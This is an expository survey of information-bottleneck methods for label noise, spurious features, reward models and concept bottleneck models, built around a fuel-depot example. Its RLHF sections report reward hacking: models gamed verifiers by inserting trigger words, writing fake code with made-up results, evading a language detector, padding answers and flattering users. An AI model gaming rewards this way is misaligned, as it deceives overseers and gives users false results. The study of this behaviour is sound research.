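Selecting clean examples seems a more plausible source of LaT-IB's robustness than compression. Its accuracy improved as Huang and colleagues weakened the compression term, and a strong term made training collapse. The selection relies on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports that assumption with a theoretical model in which a network learns the real signal first and memorizes wrong labels later. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026)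 found the reverse on arithmetic tasks when every update used the whole training set.

Even where the assumption holds for random errors, it does little to catch consistent ones. If a clerk always copies the reading from a jammed gauge, the wrong entries are easy to learn, so the method would probably classify them as clean.

### Why the ideal bottleneck filters out noise that networks memorize

The vulnerability that Huang and colleagues describe seems to contradict the ideal case, in which random errors leave the right statistic in place. That result extends to any number of classes. If the chance of each recorded label depends only on the true class w, then

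p(y|x) = Σ_w p(y|w) p(w|x).

The probabilities p(y|w) form a table called the noise transition matrix. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains that multiplying the recorded-label probabilities p(y|x) by the inverse of this matrix recovers p(w|x). Whenever the inverse exists, inputs that differ in p(w|x) also differ in p(y|x), so the ideal bottleneck separates them. For consistent errors, the matrix changes with the input, a general case that *Label Noise* (2024) describes. Inputs with different true classes can then have the same p(y|x).

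In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits after replacing every label with a randomly chosen incorrect digit. The networks learned to avoid the correct answer, and their accuracy on new images was only 0.5%. But their predictions still carried about 0.13 bits about the true digit, close to the 0.15 bits from a perfect predictor of such labels, which would give the true digit zero probability. When they instead drew every label at random from all ten digits, the matrix of label probabilities for each true digit had no inverse. Accuracy was then 10.1%, and the predictions carried less than 0.01 bits about the true digit.

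The same study reconciles the ideal result with memorization. Baygorrea and Gomes measured I(Ŷ;Y|W), the information a network's prediction Ŷ gives about the recorded label Y beyond what the true class W gives. This must be zero for new examples with random errors, because the image contains no information about how the label went wrong. It can be positive for training examples, because the network was trained on those labels. In 89 training runs, the measured value rose on the training set as networks memorized more wrong labels, but stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn errors.

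Huang and colleagues are therefore right about the training set, where storing the errors improves the bottleneck objective, but the ideal result concerns the whole population. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) reports that models trained with a closely related penalty fail to memorize completely random labels. The objective alone can't explain this, because a lookup table of the labels exactly satisfies Fischer's criterion for an ideal representation on a training set where each image occurs once. The noise in the encoder may make such a table hard to learn.

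A penalty on information in the network's weights addresses memorization more directly. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) found that fitting random labels for ten classes required the weights to store about 3.3 bits per example, the amount needed to specify one of ten labels. A sufficiently strong penalty prevented the network from memorizing the labels.

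*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) derives the corresponding limit on accuracy. Suppose 80% of digit labels are randomly chosen incorrect labels. A network whose weights hold no information about the errors must mispredict at least 80% of its training labels, while one that stores 1 bit per example can reduce this to 40.5%. The paper's method reached 20% training accuracy, exactly what a network that ignores the errors should achieve, and performed well on correctly labeled images.

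### Consistent errors in other kinds of training

Other recent experiments compare random and consistent errors without a compression penalty. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) added errors to the outlines used to train a network to identify parts of the heart in ultrasound scans. The network performed surprisingly well despite random errors, while systematic errors harmed its performance more.

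In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program called a verifier checks a language model's answers and rewards those it accepts. The models were trained on sums with decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, their success rate rose from about 20% to 90%.

Random verifier errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, the average advantage of a correct answer is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones, the learning signal is 30% as strong but still points toward correct answers.

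Consistent false acceptances were far more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models learned to use the word and their arithmetic stopped improving early. When the trigger was "python", they wrote fake program code with made-up results, and their true success rate fell almost to zero. The initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

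Consistent false rejections did much less harm. Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, because they still needed a correct answer to earn a reward. The lasting damage came from consistent errors that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem.

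A systematic error can also be harmless if it preserves the distinctions that matter. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained models to predict ratings on an ordered scale and systematically shifted some of the training ratings. This hardly changed performance on clean ratings, because the models learned new thresholds between the grades. Random errors made performance steadily worse. If every rating moves up one grade, different qualities still receive different labels, except at the top of the scale. The jammed gauge is harmful because it gives full and empty tanks the same label.

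When consistent errors do erase such distinctions, more data of the same kind cannot restore them. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) makes a similar point about databases compiled from scientific papers. Independent errors fall outside the cluster of correct values, so the values from other sources outweigh them. But if most papers repeat the same mistake, no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the truth. Finding it requires physical knowledge or a record of where each value came from.

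Egashira and colleagues tested how much outside information is enough by replacing the faulty verifier with an accurate one on some training steps. Where training had stalled, using it on one step in ten mostly restored progress. In the "python" case, preventing collapse required the accurate verifier on every other step. In most cases, the models kept producing the pattern that triggered the false acceptances and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

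## Spurious features that stop working in new environments

A network can learn the wrong feature even when every label is correct. Suppose the depot's clerk reads the sight glass correctly every day, so the log records the true fuel level. The needle usually matches the log, but it is now only a shortcut, and a network that relies on it will make errors at a depot with a worse gauge.

### Why the shortcut can be the more compressed choice

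A length penalty favors the shortcut when its rule is shorter and the data don't yet justify a longer one. Ordinary training can have a similar preference without any explicit penalty. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the strength of this preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces. In their artificial data, each feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. One feature needs a single cut-off, while the others need several because the classes alternate in bands.

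The trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect on their predictions, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one. The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always next to cars and ones next to trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

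In another test, the simple feature carried no information on a tenth of the examples, so it could predict at most 95% of labels correctly, while every complex feature still predicted them all. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Relying on it adds 0.1 bits per label to the description length, so an ideal MDL learner would switch to a complex feature once it had enough data. These networks had enough data to learn the complex features separately but did not switch, so their bias toward simple features may be stronger than description length alone would justify.

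Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early evidence came from partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They call a feature simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with the blue water behind pictures of boats. To measure the model's reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

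With more examples than weights, the expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero without a penalty, and adding the penalty creates some. Suppose the label equals the fuel level, and the needle has a correlation of 0.8 with the fuel, with both scaled to a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for the fuel and 0 for the needle. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.81 and 0.14. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so the total loss is lower when the weight on the fuel shrinks and the needle makes up part of the difference.

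Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut still rises as the penalty grows. Someone who tunes the penalty on data like the training data will therefore get a model that relies partly on the shortcut, because the shortcut helps there. They also show that a model with a very wide layer of fixed random weights behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if nobody adds one. A ridge penalty does not count bits, so these results don't apply directly to the bottleneck or to MDL, but they show that a penalty can improve ordinary test scores while making a model depend more on a shortcut.

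### Looking for features that work everywhere

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments to find features whose relation to the label stays the same. It chooses a representation Z and a classifier w to minimize the average error, on the condition that w is the best classifier for Z in each training environment. Without this condition, the method reduces to ordinary training. Suppose the gauge is wrong on 2% of days at one depot and 20% at another, and tanks are full half the time. When the needle points to "full", the right probability for the entry "full" is 98% at the first depot and 80% at the second, so no single classifier based on the needle gives the best probabilities at both. A sight glass reading gives the same probability of "full" at both depots, so a representation of the fuel level meets the condition.

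Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that this condition is often too weak for classification, and added a bottleneck. Their method chooses the classifier whose output has the least entropy among those that meet the condition and have a low enough average error. When Z is a fixed function of X, its entropy equals I(X;Z), the compression term of the information bottleneck.

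A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if it predicts the label in a way that varies. Invariant features are fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing to what they reveal about the label, and partially informative if it adds something in at least one environment.

These definitions depend on a feature's relation to the label, not to the world state. If the clerks at every depot recorded the needle's reading as the label, the needle would be the invariant feature and the fuel level would be a spurious one.

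### An example with two features

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with one invariant and one spurious feature, which can stand for the fuel level and the needle. Code "full" as +1 and "empty" as −1. The label always equals the fuel level, and the needle agrees with it with a probability p that is above one half and differs between depots. A linear classifier computes

w_inv × fuel + w_spu × needle

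and answers "full" if the result is positive.

With weights of 1 and 0.9, a full tank scores 1.9 if the needle agrees and 0.1 if it does not. An empty tank scores −1.9 or −0.1. The sign is always right, although the classifier relies heavily on the needle. The sign is also right for any other weights where w_inv is greater than |w_spu|. All these classifiers have zero error in every training environment, so they all meet the invariance condition when the loss counts wrong answers. Adding more depots of the same kind doesn't rule any of them out.

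All these classifiers remain correct at a new depot if the needle still takes only the values +1 and −1, however often the gauge is wrong. They can fail when the needle leaves its training range. Suppose a new type of gauge can read −2 when the tank is full. At that reading, the classifier with weights of 1 and 0.9 gives a score of −0.8 and classifies the tank as empty. An extreme enough reading can cause an error in any classifier that gives the needle some weight, so only w_spu = 0 is safe against every such shift.

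An entropy penalty selects the classifier that uses only the fuel level, because it has the lowest output entropy of the options with no errors. With p = 0.9, the weights 1 and 0.9 produce four different scores, with probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, so the output has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Setting w_spu to zero leaves two equally likely scores and an entropy of 1 bit. A classifier that uses only the needle also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it is wrong on 10% of days, so it fails the accuracy requirement.

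The penalty helps here because the network can predict the label from the fuel level alone, so the needle is unnecessary. But, as in the ideal case, the penalty can only distinguish the two features if they sometimes disagree in training.

In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the output, because entropy is hard to minimize directly and the variance sets an upper limit on it. In the two-feature example, gradient descent moves toward w_spu = 0 even without a penalty, but very slowly. In one setting with p = 0.9, training with the penalty reduces the ratio of w_spu to w_inv to 0.001, while ordinary training for the same time leaves it at 0.09 or more.

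### When the bottleneck is enough

No method can guarantee success in linear classification if the invariant features themselves take new values. Suppose every tank in the training data is either more than 80% full or less than 20% full. Any cut-off between 20% and 80% fits these data, so they don't determine how a clerk elsewhere would label a half-full tank. Ahuja and colleagues prove this more generally for bounded invariant features that leave a gap between the classes. Regression is easier because numerical labels determine the slope of a line, and the line continues beyond the training range.

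The table shows when each method has a guarantee in their linear models. "Bottleneck" means ordinary training with an entropy penalty. "In range" means new environments contain no new values or combinations of values.

| Task and shift | Invariant features | Ordinary training | Invariance | Bottleneck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, invariant features leave their range | Full or partial | No | No | No | No |
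| Classification, only spurious features leave their range | Full | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification, only spurious features leave their range | Partial | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification, everything in range | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification, everything in range | Partial | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression, any range | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression, any range | Partial | No | Yes | No | Yes |

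The bottleneck alone fails when the shortcut contains information about the label that the invariant features lack. Suppose the clerk records the wrong entry at random on one day in ten, then hangs a red tag on the tank if the entry is "empty", and the camera photographs the tank afterwards. The tag matches the entry on 99% of days at one depot and 95% at another. Because the tag reflects the clerk's errors, it predicts the entry better than the fuel level does. Both take 1 bit, so a bottleneck would keep the tag. In a similar example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label depends on whether two invariant features differ. Keeping both features takes 2 bits, while the shortcut takes only 1.

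The invariance condition excludes the tag, because the right probabilities for a tagged tank differ between the two depots. But it doesn't exclude a needle that is equally unreliable everywhere. If the photograph shows the fuel, the needle and the tag, the condition removes the tag and the entropy penalty removes the needle. Ahuja and colleagues prove that using both succeeds in a version of this case where invariance alone fails. They recommend using both because users seldom know whether their invariant features are fully informative.

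### Results on images

Ahuja and colleagues tested the four methods on two tasks with colored digits and two sets of photographs. In the first digit task, the label is the digit itself, and each digit has its own color in 90% to 100% of training images but a random color in testing. In the second, described earlier, the color follows a noisy label, and the test set reverses the usual colors. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures of animals, with one location held back for testing. In the COCO task, each kind of object usually has a particular background color in training but new ones in testing.

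| Task | Invariant features | Ordinary training | Invariance | Bottleneck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, color follows the digit | Full | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Digits, color follows the noisy label | Partial | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | Full | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO with colored backgrounds | Full | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

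The results mostly fit the theory. The bottleneck did best, or tied for best, on the three tasks with fully informative features, and invariance was essential on the other task. But the penalty only partly solved the problem. On the first digit task, a network trained on images with uninformative colors reached 99.0%, far above the bottleneck's 71.8%. On the second, the bottleneck's 50.2% is no better than guessing between two classes. The Terra Incognita scores had standard deviations of about one to four points between runs, which is large compared with the differences between methods.

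For the second digit task, the researchers chose the penalty strengths using examples from the test environment, which a user would not normally have. When they used examples from the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%, because a network that relies on color does very well on those examples.

Combining the penalties didn't always work on simpler data either. In one artificial task with fully informative features, the bottleneck alone had an error rate of 0% with three training environments and 2% with six, while the combined method's error rate rose from 0% to 43%. Ahuja and colleagues expect better tuning to help the combined method give the bottleneck term more weight where needed.

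### When the shortcut is also sufficient

The guarantee for fully informative features assumes that the shortcut is a noisy function of the invariant features. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows that the combined method can fail when this assumption is false.

In the first counterexample, the spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and always +2 in the other. The invariant feature equals the spurious one plus or minus 1, and its sign determines the label. Both features therefore predict the label equally well in training. Within each environment, the spurious feature is constant and has zero entropy, while the invariant feature has 1 bit, so the method selects the spurious feature. In the test environment, that feature is always 1 while the invariant feature is either −1 or 3, and the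 classifier is wrong half the time.

In the second counterexample, the invariant feature has six equally likely values and takes 2.58 bits to encode, while the spurious feature has one value for each label and takes 1 bit. The spurious feature's values reverse in the test environment, so the chosen classifier, which relies on that feature, gets every answer wrong.

Part of the invariant feature's disadvantage comes from the restriction to linear representations. A nonlinear encoder could reduce the six values to a sign, which takes 1 bit. But if the labels have no noise, the invariant feature then only ties with the shortcut, and an entropy penalty doesn't favor either one. For the penalty to help, the true feature must be sufficient to predict the label, and the shortcut must either be insufficient or have higher entropy.

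Deng and Jia propose counterfactual supervision, which uses information about what the label would be if a feature were different. This information distinguishes between features that compression alone cannot separate. At the depot, someone might find out what the clerk would write if the needle moved while the fuel stayed the same. Deng and Jia prove that their method recovers the invariant features in a linear setting, even with data from only one environment.

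### Penalties that suppress the true features

Penalties on weights can also discard the wrong features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied models that combine "known concepts", which experts have identified as causes of the outcome, with features from a pretrained network. Those features include both unrecognized causes and shortcuts, and the model can't separate the two.

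Hong and colleagues found that an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, can make a model rely more on spurious features. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unrecognized causes, and a shortcut happens to equal that sum in training. Using the causes takes two weights of 1, while using the shortcut takes one, so minimizing the L1 penalty selects the shortcut. An L2 (ridge) penalty tends to spread weight across the causes and the shortcut, which also reduces the weight on the real causes.

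In tests on artificial data, every penalty worked in a linear model if the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. When the shortcut was correlated with unrecognized causes or was a noisy copy of the outcome, L1, L2, and a hybrid of the two failed. The only penalty that worked in those cases set a separate strength for each feature according to its estimated causal effect. But the researchers supplied an effect of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so the method didn't have to identify the shortcut. In a neural network, the other penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

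Results on more realistic data were mixed. Penalties of a suitable strength stopped models from relying on color to classify handwritten digits. When models judged whether one sentence contradicts another, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made predictions worse. The penalties did little to reduce reliance on shortcuts closely tied to how long patients stayed in intensive care.

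Hong and colleagues' theoretical claim that L2 can only reduce the weight on a shortcut is too strong. In the earlier regression example, L2 raised the needle's weight from 0 to 0.14. L2 shrinks certain combinations of features, but an individual weight can still grow. In their own experiments, reliance on the shortcut sometimes increased under L2.

### Compression based on causes

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, change what the representation has to preserve. Their objective is to minimize

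I(X;Z) − βI_c(Y|do(Z)),

where I_c is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone sets Z, rather than merely observing it. Because Z is only a summary of X, setting it means choosing at random among the inputs that share a codeword and setting X to the chosen one. The red tag at the depot has a great deal of mutual information with the log entry, but moving the tag doesn't change the entry, so its causal information is zero.

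One of their examples concerns mutations at four positions in a mouse gene and their effect on body mass. The fourth mutation has no effect, but it is more common in a wild strain whose mice are lighter. With the paper's settings, mice with this mutation are about 0.4 units lighter on average, so the mutation helps to predict mass. Strain is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together. If researchers have recorded a confounder C that accounts for all such links, they can estimate the effect of an intervention with

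p(y|do(x)) = Σ_c p(c) p(y|x,c).

This compares mice within each strain and then averages the results, weighting each strain by its share of all the mice, so the apparent effect of the fourth mutation disappears.

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three small models in which they knew the right summary. The method found that summary in 100%, 98% and 95% of runs, while the ordinary bottleneck failed in the two models with confounding. These figures come from the setting with all the weight on causal information and none on compression, and the researchers gave Z exactly as many codewords as it needed. The experiments therefore support the causal term more than the compression penalty.

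Users of the method must know the effects of interventions or be able to calculate them, but they don't need a complete causal diagram. In the experiments, the researchers told the algorithm which variables to adjust for. Knowing these variables is not enough if the needle and the fuel level always agree in training, because the formula requires the probability of each entry when the two disagree, and the log contains no such days. Someone would have to move the needle by hand, or already know how the clerk takes the reading.

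A representation based on what causes the label can also miss the true state of the tank. If the clerk copies the needle's reading into the log, moving the needle by hand changes the entry, but adding fuel while the needle is held still does not. A causal bottleneck would then keep the needle's position and discard the fuel level.

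## Human judgements as the label: reward models and concept models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they think is better. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Here, X is a prompt with its answers, Y is the rater's choice, and W is the actual quality of an answer, such as whether it is correct.

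### Reward models and reward hacking

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring option an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

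Reward hacking occurs when the language model produces answers with features that raise their score but not their quality. Raters often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and the language model then pads its answers. Quality typically improves with the score at first, then declines while the score keeps rising. A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's word probabilities move away from their starting values. The penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

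### InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added an information bottleneck to the reward model instead. Their objective is to maximize

I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z|Y),

where the second term is the information Z holds about the answers beyond what it reveals about the rater's choice. In practice they minimize a variational loss like the one described earlier, with a language model as the encoder and a small network that turns Z (128 numbers at the best setting) into a score. The hope is that Z will keep the detail that raters value and drop mere length.

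They first tested it in a simulation, with a large reward model in place of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, after reversing a quarter of them at random. Language models trained with the standard reward model eventually got worse, as scored by the large model, while those trained with InfoRM kept improving. Random errors are the favorable case for a bottleneck. The simulation also could not reveal a bias in the large model's judgements, because its scores were treated as the truth.

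In tests with real human preferences, GPT-4 compared the resulting chatbots' answers. On prompts asking for help, InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard reward model and lost 12.0%. Against the standard model with a KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. On summaries of online posts, it won about 70% of comparisons with either version. But GPT-4 was asked for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give", so these win rates measure predicted preference, and appealing to a widely shared bias would help an answer win.

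The compression penalty may explain only part of the gain. On prompts that test harmlessness, the trained chatbot beat its starting version in 75.8% of comparisons, excluding ties, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the best setting. Its win rate was still 70.4% with a weight of 0.0001, which almost removes the penalty, but fell to 54.6% with a weight of 2.

### Outliers as a warning sign

InfoRM's representation also helps detect some kinds of reward hacking. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag answers that were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. These answers lay far from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's Z. Outliers in a standard reward model were a less reliable sign of reward hacking. The researchers clustered the trained model's answers, measured each cluster's distance from the nearest of the starting model's answers, and summed these distances, weighted by cluster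 size. This total jumped suddenly when outliers appeared, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

The follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses Mahalanobis distance, which treats a deviation as larger in directions where the original answers vary little. It also subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward during training. The table shows how often each version won and lost against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

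| Language model | Helpfulness, InfoRM | Harmlessness, InfoRM | Harmlessness, InfoRM with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |

InfoRM alone lost more often than it won on harmlessness with two of the four models, and adding the distance penalty reversed this. The penalty discourages answers unlike those the starting model gave. A fluent answer that flatters the user meets none of GPT-4's three criteria for hacking, and it may not be an outlier if the starting model already flattered users.

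### Tests against correct answers

Miao and colleagues tested reward models more directly for truth, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. With all four language models, InfoRM chose the correct answer more often than the standard reward model. The gain was 6.2 percentage points for Llama2-7B, but only 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, which already had the highest accuracy.

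Other groups' results are less favorable. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two chatbots with InfoRM and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. One chatbot's average score stayed at 62.8%, and the other's fell slightly, from 55.7% to 55.3%.

The worst result comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, who used reward models to train a language model on mathematics. The language model's accuracy on problems like those in training started at 66.9%. It rose to 67.8% with a standard reward model but fell to 48.0% with InfoRM, even though the scores InfoRM gave it improved. Before this training, InfoRM had predicted the recorded preferences almost as well as the standard reward model (66.1%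 accuracy compared with 67.9%). Both groups were promoting rival methods and may have tuned InfoRM less carefully than its inventors did. Still, these tests compare final answers with known solutions, so they are better evidence about truth than GPT-4's preferences.

### Biases that raters share

A bottleneck on a reward model removes what is irrelevant to the recorded preferences. If raters prefer responses that agree with them, agreement is relevant to their choices, and the objective does not favor removing it.

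An ideal bottleneck can keep the raters' bias and also lose information about which answers are correct. Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point for a correct answer and one for an answer that agrees with the user. A correct answer that disagrees and a wrong answer that agrees both score 1, so raters are equally likely to choose either. Because their choices depend only on the total score, the ideal bottleneck keeps only that total and gives both answers the same codeword. Nobody could tell from Z which one is correct, even though raters value correctness as much as agreement. Without the penalty, a reward model could have represented correctness and agreement separately.

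None of the InfoRM experiments measures how much of real raters' shared bias the penalty leaves in place. The closest tests add an artificial bias to the data. Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into some answers in a preference dataset and varied how often it appeared in the preferred answer. They then tested whether reward models still chose the better answer when the worse one began with the phrase. The table gives accuracy when they altered 80% of the training data, and DIR is their own method.

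| Chance that the phrase was in the preferred answer | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 85.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

InfoRM still learned to use the phrase, but less than the standard model did. Its accuracy was 7.9 points lower when the phrase usually marked the preferred answer than when it usually marked the rejected one, compared with 11.0 points for the standard model. In a similar test by Yang and colleagues with a different opening phrase, accuracy fell by 4.0 points for InfoRM and 11.4 for the standard model.

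At large β (in the notation used here), an ideal bottleneck would keep such a phrase, as it kept the red tag at the depot, because the phrase helps predict the choice even when the quality of both answers is known. A stronger penalty can drop features that predict the choice only weakly, which may explain InfoRM's partial resistance. But it would drop both weak biases and truths that are only weakly rewarded.

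The rival methods try to add information that the preferences don't contain. DIR penalizes the information Z holds about a particular bias, so someone has to name the bias and label it in the training data. Yang and colleagues' method splits the representation in two and lets only the "causal" half affect the score. It lost just 1.7 points in their phrase test. However, that half is still trained on human preferences, so agreement belongs in it if agreement causes raters to prefer an answer.

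Studies of reward models without a bottleneck suggest that real biases are harder to remove than an inserted phrase. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to favor agreement with the user, on questions where the reward model identifies the right answer if the user doesn't suggest one. The paper classes sycophancy among the biases that lie along the same direction in the model's internal activity as the reward itself, so simple linear corrections do little to remove them. One would expect this if the model had combined quality and agreement into a single total.

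Restricting a reward model to named features does not solve the problem either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a rubric, a list of named behaviors, and learns a weight for each. The preferences used to train it came from Gemma, a Google language model, following the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model learned a positive weight for it. The proposed remedy is to forbid positive weights on behaviors that people have marked as undesirable. This works because people can use the names to add a judgement that is missing from the preferences.

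### Concept models and leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which Galliamov and colleagues study, apply the same idea to other tasks. They base the final prediction only on concepts that people have named and labeled. A user can correct a wrong concept, which changes the final prediction. At the depot, the concept could be the fuel level, labeled with dipstick readings, and the final label would still be the clerk's entry.

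The weakness is leakage, in which concept values carry information beyond what their names mean. Suppose the clerk copies a needle that sticks at "full" on 10% of days. For an empty tank, the network could output a fuel level of 0.01 when the needle works and 0.02 when it is stuck. Both values round to the correct fuel level, but the final layer can use the difference between them to reproduce every false entry in the log. A user who corrects a concept value may also erase hidden information that the final layer relies on, with unpredictable results.

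Galliamov and colleagues penalize I(X;C), the information that the concept values C hold about the input, because compressing only an earlier layer could still let leaked information through. Whether this penalty removes a leak depends on what the leak predicts. In the depot example, the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 adds 0.235 bits about the photograph and 0.235 bits about the log. The penalty removes it only if the objective gives more weight to a bit about the photograph than to a bit about the log. If the clerk read the sight glass instead, the leak would add nothing about the log, and any penalty would favor removing it.

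In their experiments, the penalty consistently improved predictions of the final labels on one dataset, photographs of birds, where it raised species accuracy in all 14 comparisons. In one standard design, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. On a set of everyday objects, the same design improved from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network with no concept layer. Results on a third set, of animals, were mixed.

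Concept accuracy matters more for truthfulness, and it improved much less. On the bird photographs it rose or fell by less than one percentage point. On the animal photographs it fell in 12 of 14 comparisons, by up to 1.3 points. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially less leakage and more reliable corrections by users. The penalty therefore seems to keep extra information out of the concept values, but their accuracy seems to come from the concept labels.

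If the concept labels at the depot are good dipstick readings, a user can ignore the final prediction and read the fuel level from the concept layer, even on days when the log is wrong.

### Adding a causal graph

Even when a model's concepts are correct, its final layer may use them badly. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from both smoking and coughing, which could suggest that suppressing a cough lowers the risk of cancer. The paper's method arranges the concepts in a causal graph and predicts each one from its direct causes. A standard algorithm proposes the graph from data. If the data don't determine the direction of a link, the method asks a language model with access to relevant documents ten times and uses the most frequent answer. De Felice and colleagues report that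 their models rely less on spurious correlations and respond better to corrections, without losing accuracy.

The graph governs how concepts affect one another, but a neural encoder still has to extract them from the input. If color and shape always agree in a set of digit images, the encoder can identify the digit from its color, and the graph does not discourage this. The design may also allow leakage. Each concept is a weighted sum of its causes, but the network computes new weights for every image, so information can reach the final prediction through the weights as well as through the concept values.

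Concept labels can also be wrong. When no human labels exist, De Felice and colleagues have a language model suggest the concepts and a second model label each image by how well it matches a concept's name. If the second model labeled a tank as full because the needle pointed to "full", the fuel concept would repeat the gauge's errors. Dipstick readings avoid this problem if they include days when the needle was stuck.

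## Prediction of many things at once

So far the depot's network has had to predict only one kind of record. Many models predict far more kinds of things, and a language model has to predict almost anything that people write. Predicting many things at once provides the best argument that compression leads to truth. A representation used for many targets must contain what each target depends on, and the most compact way to do this may be to represent the few causes that the targets share.

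### A second record at the depot

In the earlier example, a clerk copies the reading of a needle that sticks at "full" on 10% of days. Keeping the fuel level as well as the needle reading took 0.242 extra bits and did not improve the prediction of the clerk's record. In an extended version of the example, a driver also fills the tank every afternoon and records how much fuel went in. An empty tank takes a full load and a full tank takes none, so this record depends on the fuel level, not the needle. The network must predict both records from the morning's photograph.

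| Z keeps | Bits about the photograph | Bits about the clerk's entry | Bits about both records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The needle reading | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
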